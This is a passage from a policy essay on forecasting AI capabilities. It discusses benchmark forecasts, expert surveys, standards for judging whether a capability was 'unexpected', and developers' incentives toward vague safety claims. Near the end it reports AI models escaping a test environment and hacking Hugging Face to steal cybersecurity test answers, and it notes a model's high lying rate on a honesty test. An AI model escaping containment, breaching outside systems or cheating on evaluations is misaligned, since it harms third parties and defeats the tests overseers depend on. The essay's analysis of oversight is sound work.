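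Chan offers two remedies that don't depend on the formula. The regulator could assess the reasoning behind a forecast and mark it down if the arguments are vague. It could also look for developers that consistently overestimate across many evaluations. Both would help with yes-or-no abilities, where the forecast has no width to penalise.

One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a sensible range sometimes scores worse than one chosen with little thought, as in the right-hand column of the table. The outside body should average the scores over all the tests and compare the developer's average with the control group's. If the tests use different scales, it should first convert them to a common one so that the tests with the largest numbers don't dominate the average.

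### How well people have predicted test scores

*AI forecasting two years in* describes the best-known early attempt to register predictions in advance, a project that collected forecasts in 2021 for several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition maths problems. The forecast was that the best AI system would solve 12.7% of the MATH problems in mid-2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%.

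A later survey went better. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a questionnaire in which the website AI Digest asked 421 people, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

The table also includes forecasts to January 2026 that Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from earlier models in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

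| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Best score at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | none | 40.7% |

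The survey medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and every benchmark median was closer to the outcome than to the starting score, which is much better than the MATH forecast. However, the FrontierMath median overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The model's score of about 24% was already higher than the median of the forecasts made before the announcement, so it passed a year-ahead prediction within weeks.

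The survey's worst miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 62 and the actual score was 82. The scoring example used this outcome and an invented range of 52 to 72, so a forecaster who had allowed ten points either side of the median would have scored 220. Epoch AI read a few dozen forecasters' reasons and suspects that many didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would bring.

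The organisers also gave forecasters an outdated baseline, listing 35% as the best Cybench score, unaware that the US government's AI institute had already measured o1 at 45%. The protocol therefore needs an agreed sheet of facts, because otherwise a bad forecast may only reflect old data.

People also disagreed about the starting point for SWE-bench Verified. Some forecasters reasoned upwards from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3. But according to Binksmith and colleagues, that figure came from the best of five attempts, and the survey counted only single attempts. This may partly explain why the median forecast was too high.

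*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) also found that, across the wider record, testing procedures changed over time and new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the same scale. The survey's outcomes have some of these faults. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks specified in the question, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. An error of six points can move a result across the upper limit of a forecast range.

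The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from Low to Medium in cybersecurity and 65% in model autonomy, and both happened. Forecasters gave a 30% chance of a rise from Medium to High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Epoch AI counts as having happened. Epoch AI calls that forecast an underestimate, which it attributes mainly to people not expecting models to help non-experts so much. But events with a 30% chance happen quite often, so this rise was not a surprise by any reasonable threshold.

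It is also unclear whether the event in the question took place. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they wouldn't be able to resolve the question, because the new framework tracked these risks differently. Epoch AI later resolved it as "yes" because GPT-5.2 seems to meet the old definition. A registered prediction about a threshold should therefore include the definition and a rule for what happens if the developer changes it.

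Forecasters did worse on AI's effect on the economy. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was about $30 billion. Most of the forecasters had some background in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between that half and the rest.

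### Forecasts from trends and from language models

Pimpale and colleagues predicted benchmark scores with a statistical method instead of asking people. They fitted a straight line relating a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and then an S-shaped curve relating that rating to the score on each benchmark. When they tested the method on older models, predicting later results from earlier ones, the typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points.

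Elicitation made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with the simple tools Pimpale and colleagues used, and 62.2% with the best public ones. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% or 55% for weakly elicited models and 85% or 87% for well-elicited ones (the paper gives both figures in each case). A developer that registered a single number without specifying the tools could point to whichever forecast turned out to be right.

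The table shows their forecasts for well-elicited models, except on RE-Bench, where they had no data from strong elicitation. They warned that their RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 might be too low, and it was. They had expected models to match the expert score of 1.0 around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. The true date fell inside that range, but a range of nearly eight years is of little use as a baseline.

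The survey and the statistical method made nearly the same errors, with forecasts six or seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and at least 16 points too low on Cybench. Asking more people or averaging several methods would therefore not have prevented the Cybench miss, and a control group could have made the same error as the developer. If a finding surprises both groups, it is better evidence of the state of forecasting than of the developer's competence.

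Language models can also make forecasts. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 written descriptions of tests, without their names or any results, and asked it to predict how GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored. Its average error was about 15 points out of 100, compared with 21 to 23 points for always guessing the average score. In a small trial, seven PhD students in relevant fields were off by 19.6 points on average.

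An average error of 15 points is large. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a well-calibrated 90% range would be about 60 points wide. It would score 60 even when it contains the outcome, which isn't much better than the 100 for a range that covers every possible result. GPT-5 was more useful for ranking tests by difficulty, where it did well above chance. A developer's forecasts should be more accurate, because developers have plenty of earlier scores to work from and Park and colleagues gave GPT-5 none.

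Language models are improving at forecasting in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which relies largely on analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, puts AI systems ahead of the public but behind the best forecasters. Either level of skill would be good enough for a cheap control group that could forecast every test for every release. The outside body would have to use a model trained before the results existed, because a later model might recall them from training.

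The most careful registered forecasts concern very small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small language models on artificial languages and predicted when each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. A simpler component, which attends to the previous word, forms first. When this component appeared, Howe forecast with 90% confidence that induction would follow 825 to 1,125 training steps later.

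Howe published the rule in a dated public record before training any of the models that would test it. All ten results fell within the range in a new configuration, and nine of ten did with a new artificial language. The rule gave warning about 1,000 steps ahead, roughly 15% of the training run. Howe also tested for false alarms by training models that could not acquire induction, and the rule raised none in these two trials.

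Howe then tried to break the rule and found that halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one, in which the alarm comes about 84% of the way to the ability, and this passed another blind test with all five results correct. A developer could copy this method, including publishing failures, but couldn't yet expect the same accuracy, because nobody has found a similar early sign for an ability as complicated as planning a cyberattack.

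### What developers have forecast

According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Before training finished, it also registered a prediction of GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming exercises. Both predictions were accurate. OpenAI published them together with the results, so outsiders never had a dated copy to check. It wrote that it planned to register predictions for various abilities before training future large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

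For dangerous abilities, OpenAI's forecasts have been much vaguer. The o3 card included a warning that models would cross the High threshold in biology "in the near future". Binksmith and colleagues note that this warning had already appeared in the system card for Deep Research, a research assistant released in early 2025. The warning was right about the direction, but it had no date or probability, so nobody could have scored it.

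The EU Code of Practice sets a more precise requirement in Measure 1.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. For each risk with defined tiers, a signatory must estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

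A probability distribution over dates would work well as a baseline. Suppose a signatory gives a 3% chance of reaching the next cybersecurity tier by March and a 50% chance by December. If outsiders show in March that its current model is already in that tier, the finding is a surprise at the 5% level, but the same finding in December would not be. This calculation is impossible if the signatory gives only a time range with no stated confidence.

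The AI Office receives every version of the framework, so it should be able to recover old estimates. As with Model Reports, though, the public may see only a summary or nothing. Signatories must also use their best efforts to gather information after release that would improve the estimates. The Code doesn't require anyone to score the estimates, although a signatory that is supposed to consider the accuracy of past assessments when setting its safety margin would have good reason to do so. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based largely on the Code, that developers can use as a template. It includes a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

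Under Measure 1.1, signatories may also draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys that they produce with other providers. This would help because every developer releases only a few models a year and so has few forecasts to learn from. The obvious place to organise this work is the Signatory Taskforce, where the companies meet the AI Office. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office explained at the meeting of 17 July 2026 how analysing the use of released models can support risk assessment, which could also improve timeline estimates. CADE's account doesn't mention joint forecasts.

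Companies may be reluctant to share their expectations because competitors could use a timeline for the next tier to guess when the next product will arrive. Each company could instead send its estimates separately to the AI Office, which would publish only the median and the spread. With only a handful of companies at the frontier, even those figures might reveal more than some of them would like.

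### Abilities that nobody thought to test

The main limit of registering predictions before release is that nobody registers a forecast for an ability that nobody thought to test. Better scoring doesn't remove this limit.

Registered forecasts would still reveal some unforeseen discoveries. Chan mentions chain-of-thought prompting, in which users get a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers discovered it after the release of GPT-3, and it led to large, unexpected improvements on many tasks. Nobody could have registered a forecast about the technique before it was invented. But a forecast of the best score anyone would reach on a set of reasoning problems would have worked, since the new scores would have landed above the range whatever the method. The forecast would have needed renewing, because GPT-3 came out in 2020 and the technique became widely known in 2022,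 long after a six-month forecast would have expired.

An entirely new kind of ability is harder to forecast, because if no test exists, there is no score to predict. Having outsiders choose the tests helps, because they will think of dangers that the developer's staff did not. A control group could also suggest tests. Under Measure 3.2 of the Code, signatories must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours, and anything found before release can go on the list. A catch-all forecast for unlisted abilities records how complete the developer thinks its list is, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular discovery was foreseeable.

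Even Howe's method, which can warn of an ability before it appears, works only if somebody has already named the ability and its early signs are known. In one of the artificial languages, attending to the previous word was useful for other reasons, and the simple alarm went off in all ten models that could never acquire induction. Howe had to combine the alarm with another signal to remove these false positives, which was possible only because researchers already understood how induction forms.

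If a newly found ability appears in no forecast, a registry can show that the developer didn't predict it, but not whether anyone else would have if asked.

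## Whose expectation counts: the developer's or the field's

Anyone who calls a capability unexpected has to say who didn't expect it. A developer can miss something that outside researchers would have predicted, and it can know things about its model that outsiders don't.

Under a developer-relative standard, a capability is unexpected if it contradicts what the developer had stated or believed when it released the model. Under a field-relative standard, it is unexpected if informed people outside the company would not have predicted it from public information. The probability rule works for both standards. The probability of a result at least as high as x is P_D(X ≥ x) under the developer's distribution and P_F(X ≥ x) under the outsiders'. Each probability can be above or below the threshold α, so there are four cases.

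| Who did not expect it | Likely reason | What it calls for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer and outsiders | Nobody had a method that brought the ability out | A better method of testing, which other developers should use too | Prompting GPT-3 to reason step by step |
| Developer only | The developer tested badly or overlooked published work | A correction by the developer, and a fresh look at the safeguards | Meta's hacking tests |
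| Outsiders only | The developer had test results that outsiders lacked | Disclosure of what the developer knew, and since when | Exploit writing by Claude Mythos Preview |
| Nobody | None, because the forecasts were good | No correction, though the safeguards may still be too weak | Hacking by GPT-6 Astra, after OpenAI's warning |

### One technique, two kinds of surprise

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses step-by-step prompting as an example of a sudden jump in capability. The report is a survey of the evidence, and more than 100 independent experts helped to shape it. Researchers discovered step-by-step prompting after GPT-3's release, and models got much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them this way, when one might have expected gradual improvement as the models grew.

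Nobody had registered a forecast, so the evidence that this surprised both OpenAI and the field is indirect. Many people could use GPT-3 and the technique takes almost no effort to try, yet it took about two years to spread. Retesting was more useful than blaming OpenAI for missing it, because old low scores on reasoning tasks were no longer good evidence of what GPT-3 or any similar model could do.

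Meta ran its hacking tests later, when the technique was common knowledge, and still left it out, along with tools. Few outsiders would have guessed that adding both would raise the score on one set of tasks to 100%, but most would have expected a large improvement, so the finding mainly surprised Meta. Meta needed to issue a correction and explain why its testers had left out methods already in common use.

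### Mythos Preview, ahead of trend in one skill

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. It claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence for both claims.

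For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several of the benchmarks.

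The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the organisations may have found more because they looked harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was better mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws matter.

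One model can therefore belong in two rows of the table. Its skill at finding flaws was probably no great surprise to anyone who had followed earlier models. Its skill at writing exploits exceeded what outsiders would have predicted from the trend, but Anthropic knew about it from its own tests. Anthropic disclosed this skill when it announced the model, as this case requires. Outsiders don't know how long Anthropic had known, or whether its staff were surprised when they first saw the results.

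Whether a seven-month lead counts as a surprise depends on how much leading models usually scatter around the trend, and Epoch AI gave no figure for that. Its interval implies a measurement error with a standard deviation of about three months. If models also scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of one month, the probability of a result at least seven months ahead is about 1%. If that standard deviation is five months, the probability is about 12%, and the result is not a surprise at a 5% threshold. Epoch AI published this comparison two months after the announcement, so it wasn't a forecast registered in advance.

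### The developer's own record

The best argument for judging by the developer's expectation is that it is written down. A system card has a date and a known author, and readers can check a finding against it without first deciding who belongs to "the field". It also records what the company believed about the model when it decided to release it, which a regulator investigating an accident would want to know.

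If the developer's own expectation is the baseline, a developer can benefit from testing less thoroughly. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models. Company A spends two months testing its model on hacking and reports that the model can probably break into a small company's network. Company B runs one quick test, gets a low score and reports that its model is poor at hacking. Outsiders then use each model to break into such a network. The result is expected for A and unexpected for B, so if "unexpected" serves as an excuse, B has one only because it tested badly.

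The other problem is private knowledge. Anthropic's board saw scores for Claude Opus 4 that the public card left out, so a score that contradicted the card might not have surprised the board. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a general problem. Developers know how their models did on internal tests and what safety problems came up during development, and much of this never becomes public. Leading companies also have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, and staff who have spent months with the next model will have a good idea of what better training or tools could soon get out of the current one.

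A standard based on what the developer believed would also cover knowledge it never published. But applying that standard would require access to internal reports and messages, which most people who want to judge a finding will never have.

### What "the field" expected

Judging by outsiders' expectations solves the problem of company B, because its poor test doesn't change what informed people elsewhere could have predicted. A developer also can't make a predictable ability look unforeseeable by keeping quiet about it. Secrecy can still lower expectations indirectly, since outsiders learn much of what they know from developers' publications. If every company hid its hacking results, outsiders would expect too little, and each new discovery would look like bad luck.

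It is also hard to establish what the field thinks. Even after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, informed people disagreed about how big a change it was. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AISI, called it a step up at a time when models' hacking skills were already improving rapidly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) pointed to a notable jump two months earlier, with Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought Mythos did not break the trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* describes opinions ranging from potential damage in the hundreds of billions to "overhyped".

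An official consensus document doesn't solve this, because it ages quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the most capable systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes. Anyone who took the February figure as the field's expectation would have been surprised by a result that METR had already published. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that reviews like theirs are static snapshots of a rapidly moving field.

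### What biologists and forecasters expected

The best evidence on what the field expects comes from biology, where researchers collected predictions before a trial produced results. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use that summer's leading AI models, some without their biological safeguards. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

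In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted.

| | Success with the internet only | Success with the internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
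| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual figures were five people out of 76 and four out of 77, so the trial found no significant difference on this measure. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the AI group did better on almost all of the narrower measures, but the main result was far below the forecasts. So the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners. Epoch AI had drawn the opposite conclusion from AI Digest's survey, but that survey asked about a company's risk rating, which the company can raise as a precaution without proof that beginners succeed in a laboratory.

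The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate predictions. There were only 17 of them, so the gap is noisy, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one trial. But a result of 35% would have been below the median virologist's prediction and more than twice the median superforecaster's, so the choice of experts could easily decide whether a finding counts as a surprise.

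Experts have also made the opposite mistake, underestimating how soon AI would reach a given test score. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts had put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached that level.

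Together, the surveys suggest that experts underestimated how well models would answer questions and then overestimated how much those answers would help novices. This somewhat supports OpenAI's conclusion that o3 could not yet give novices meaningful help, despite its expert-level answers.

The field's expectation can also change abruptly. After the forecasters in the Active Site study learned the results, 65 of them answered a second survey. Their median prediction for the AI group in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was 7%, and the middle half of the predictions lay between 6% and 7.5%. If a repeat found 25%, that would be roughly what the same people had predicted for 2025 before they saw the results, but more than three times what they predicted afterwards.

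The second set of predictions may have overcorrected. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyzes the participants' laboratory notebooks and their chats with the models. One task included choosing the right DNA fragments and the right method for joining them, which people could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got far enough to request materials, 31 used the wrong fragments or method in their last attempt, and 12 of the other 29 completed the task. The models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so Rodriguez and colleagues think later trials could find that AI helps more. A 25% success rate would be less surprising to somebody who had read this analysis than to somebody who had read only the trial's main result.

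### Holding the developer to what an expert would know

A hybrid standard could keep the advantages of both. Under the simplest version, a capability is unexpected only if neither the developer nor informed outsiders gave it a probability of at least α. A capability would then not count as unexpected just because Company B's own test was poor, or because outsiders hadn't seen a developer's private results.

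A more demanding version asks what a competent expert would have predicted at the time of release, given everything public and the developer's own records. European product liability law applies a related test, based on what the state of knowledge allowed a producer to discover. In symbols, the capability is unexpected if

P_E(X ≥ x) < α

where P_E is that expert's distribution.

The two versions differ when the relevant facts are split between people who don't talk to each other. Suppose a developer has trained its model heavily on writing exploits without publishing this, while outside researchers have built a new tool that doubles models' scores on long attacks. Neither group knows what the other has done. If somebody then combines the model with the tool and the model breaks into a well-defended network, neither group will have expected it, but an expert who knew both facts would have.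 Under the demanding version, the developer should have seen this coming, most obviously by letting outside researchers test the model before release.

The expert standard gives sensible answers in the earlier cases. Meta should have expected its models to do better with tools and reasoning. Any expert would have learned about the exploits from Anthropic's test results. Step-by-step prompting probably still counts as a surprise, because it took so long to become common knowledge even though many competent people were using GPT-3.

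The weakness is that the expert is imaginary. Once people know the answer, they find it hard to say honestly what they would have predicted, and in a dispute two hired experts would soon be contradicting each other. The virologists' forecasts also show that expertise in a subject doesn't make somebody good at predicting what AI will do for it.

A registered panel would help with both problems. It should include forecasters as well as specialists in the danger and, unlike the control group in a registered-prediction scheme, it should see the developer's confidential results before release. For an ability that nobody asked the panel about, a regulator could run a blind test before the finding becomes public. It would give experts who haven't heard of the finding the information available at release and ask them how likely each of, say, 20 possible abilities is, including the real one. The developer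 can hardly call the ability unforeseeable if the experts give it a 30% chance, but has a good case if they rate it below most of the invented ones.

A small company could not afford a panel for every release, but several companies could share one, or a government institute could run it. The experts should also have more time with the records when the danger is greater, because they will foresee less in a week than in three months.

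### How predictable are jumps in ability?

If abilities often appear without warning, even the best panel will miss many of them, and most findings will belong in the first row of the table. Bengio and colleagues write that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are, and that nobody can yet tell whether new forecasting methods will make them easier to predict. Grey and Segerie (2025) write more confidently in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, which fits the virology test but not the laboratory trial.

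Part of the disagreement is about whether the jumps are real or come from how testers score the results. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right to pass, and it succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*. Its chance of passing is *p*¹⁰.

| Success at each step | Chance of passing the whole task |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

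When a task requires a model to complete many steps in a row, its pass rate stays near zero as its success rate at each step rises from 50% to 80%, then increases sharply as that rate improves further. A tester who records only passes sees a sudden new ability, while one who records each step sees steady improvement and could have forecast the jump. The jump is still real for a hacking victim, because an attack that fails at the ninth step does much less damage than one that succeeds.

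When AISI tests models' hacking on simulated networks, it counts the average number of steps they complete, whereas OpenAI records only whether a model ever completes the whole attack. AISI's method should give earlier warning. But as Epoch AI notes, AISI gave no average for Mythos Preview on one of its two networks, only that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Without the average, outsiders can't tell whether earlier models had been getting steadily closer to completing it.

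Counting steps would not have predicted the effect of step-by-step prompting, because the model stayed the same and people found a better way to use it. Forecasters can widen their ranges to allow for such discoveries, as they can for any expected gain from elicitation. But they would need a record of how large past discoveries were, and a jump as large as the one on Meta's hacking tasks is outside almost any range a developer would think reasonable to publish.

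## Why a developer may gain from vague capability claims

Forecasts, panels and probability rules all depend on developers making definite claims. But a developer that publishes a firm limit on what its model can do risks being proved wrong by outsiders, and it can avoid that risk by being vague. Whether it gains from vagueness depends on how much readers reward precise claims and how much being contradicted would harm it.

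### The trust premium and the penalty

Suppose a developer is choosing between two sentences for its system card. One states a firm limit, such as "the model gets through a monitored company network in at most one attempt in ten". The other is "the model is very capable but stays below our threshold". The figures in this example are invented.

The firm limit is worth $10 million to the developer, because banks and other cautious customers sign contracts sooner. The vague sentence is worth $4 million. The difference, $6 million, is the trust premium, T. There is a 15% chance, q, that outsiders break the firm limit within a year, which would cost the developer a penalty, L, in lost business, hurried safeguards and fines. Nothing can contradict the vague sentence, so it brings no penalty. The firm limit is the better choice if

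T > qL

| Penalty if outsiders break the limit | Expected cost | Gain from choosing the firm limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $0.15 million | $5.85 million |
| $20 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| $40 million | $6 million | None |
| $80 million | $12 million | A loss of $6 million |

The two sentences are equally profitable at a penalty of T/q, which is $40 million. At a penalty of $80 million, the firm limit would be more profitable only if the trust premium were above $12 million. California's maximum fine under SB 53, $1 million per violation, belongs in the first row, so it would hardly affect the choice. Lost customers and expensive safeguards would matter much more. Nobody has measured the trust premium, and it may be close to zero for customers who choose a model for its price and coding ability.

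When xAI released a model that conflicted with its own commitment, anyone could see the conflict because the limit was a number. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reports that in August 2025 xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

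Google had more room to interpret its own commitment, because it promises new risk tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance" without saying how much is material. In February 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its tests of the older model still applied, and later said that it had run additional ones. Outsiders could only argue about whether the 53-point rise was material.

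The chance of a contradiction also depends on how well the developer has tested. Suppose it is 5% for a careful developer and 30% for a careless one, with the same trust premium of $6 million. The careful developer breaks even at a penalty of $120 million and the careless one at $20 million. Between those penalties, only the careful developer publishes a firm limit, so readers can take the limit as a sign of good testing. Below $20 million both publish one, so readers can't tell them apart, and above $120 million neither does. A regulator that keeps raising the penalty for wrong claims will therefore eventually get less information, unless it also discourages vague claims.

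### Cheap talk and telling silences

A developer can be vague without bad intentions. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Crawford and Sobel analysed "cheap talk", meaning messages that take no effort or expense to send and that the listener can't check. In their model, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't, and the two want somewhat different things.

Suppose a model's danger lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants safeguards exactly as strict as the danger. The developer knows the true value and always wants safeguards 0.1 less strict. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the safeguards it wants and those adopted. If the regulator took exact numbers at face value, the developer would report a value 0.1 too low. The regulator would then learn to add 0.1, the developer would lower its reports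 further, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from exact numbers.

Coarse categories can be credible even when a developer wants weaker safeguards than the regulator does. With these numbers, the most informative credible system has two categories, "low" for danger up to 0.7 and "high" above it. The regulator responds to "low" with safeguards of 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85, the middle of each range. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.7 would like safeguards of 0.6, halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent between the categories. Developers below 0.7 prefer "low" and those above it prefer "high", so all of them report truthfully, although "low" covers 70% of the scale.

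If the two sides' interests differed by only 0.02, the developer could credibly distinguish five categories. If they differed by 0.25 or more, its claims would convey no information. So demanding more detail doesn't help much unless somebody can check it or the developer's interests move closer to the public's.

A developer has less to gain from withholding results when they can be checked. Grossman and Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, considered a seller who can withhold evidence of quality but can't fake it. Suppose ten developers have certified danger scores of 1 through 10, and the public assumes that a silent developer is average, at 5.5. Those with scores of 1 to 5 publish to show that they are safer than that. The silent ones now average 8, so the developers with 6 and 7 publish too. The average rises to 9, so the developer with 8 publishes, and then so does the one with 9. Only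 the developer with a score of 10 is still silent, and the public can infer its score from that.

By this logic, silence should always look bad. In practice it often doesn't:

- Publishing can be costly for good reasons, for example because test details would help attackers.
- A silent developer may never have run the test. If the public knows that half of all developers haven't, and danger scores are spread evenly, the worst 41% of those that did are better off hiding among them.
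- Readers may not notice what is missing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin ran laboratory experiments in which people who received no information were not suspicious enough of the senders who had withheld it.
- People may disagree about which result is good. A high hacking score attracts security firms and alarms regulators.

The second reason also gives a developer a motive not to test if it would have to reveal what it learned.

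*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project noticed in September 2026 that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. In the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May to comply with SB 53, OpenAI had said it would give each new model a tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework does not assess loss of control, so the models' system cards contained no rating for that danger under either framework.

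Grossman and Milgrom's argument would lead a reader to assume the worst tier. A more mundane possibility is that OpenAI wrote the second framework for lawyers and its safety staff kept using the first.

### What each wording excludes

| Wording | Where OpenAI used it | A finding that would contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "On the cusp", "in the near future" | o3 in biology; GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in cybersecurity | None about the model itself; only a long wait with no later model crossing the threshold, and no date fixes how long |
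| "Cannot rule out" | GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity | None that outsiders are likely to produce |
| No "definitive evidence" | GPT-5 in biology; GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity | Internal records showing that OpenAI had such evidence |
| Below a threshold with undefined terms | GPT-5.2-Codex in cybersecurity | Only an extreme result, such as repeated unaided break-ins at well-defended companies |
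| "Can rule out" | GPT-5.3-Codex in AI self-improvement | Work at the level of a strong mid-career research engineer |

OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices in biology mostly softens its claim that o3 was below the threshold. If a researcher showed that o3 could already help novices, that claim would be only slightly wrong, and readers would remember the warning. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* card of November 2025, OpenAI gave the same warning about cybersecurity, again without a date. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High within three months, but the warning would have looked equally good if the change had taken a year.

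A developer that says it "cannot rule out" an ability is claiming only that the probability is above zero, or above some small number it hasn't stated. That claim holds whether the model turns out to have the ability or every attempt to show it fails. "No definitive evidence" describes the developer's evidence rather than the model, so a later discovery about the model can't contradict it, though a court with access to the company's files could.

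A claim that uses an undefined term does rule something out, but people can dispute what. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several safety experts thought the models had met OpenAI's definition of Critical. Part of that definition concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models at Critical but conceded that the phrase left room for dispute. It might require a flaw that gives deep control of an operating system, and nobody knew whether the models had used one.

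OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models had reached Critical. The answer mattered a great deal to the company because OpenAI requires safeguards against a Critical model's risks during development, whatever its release plans, and has said it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

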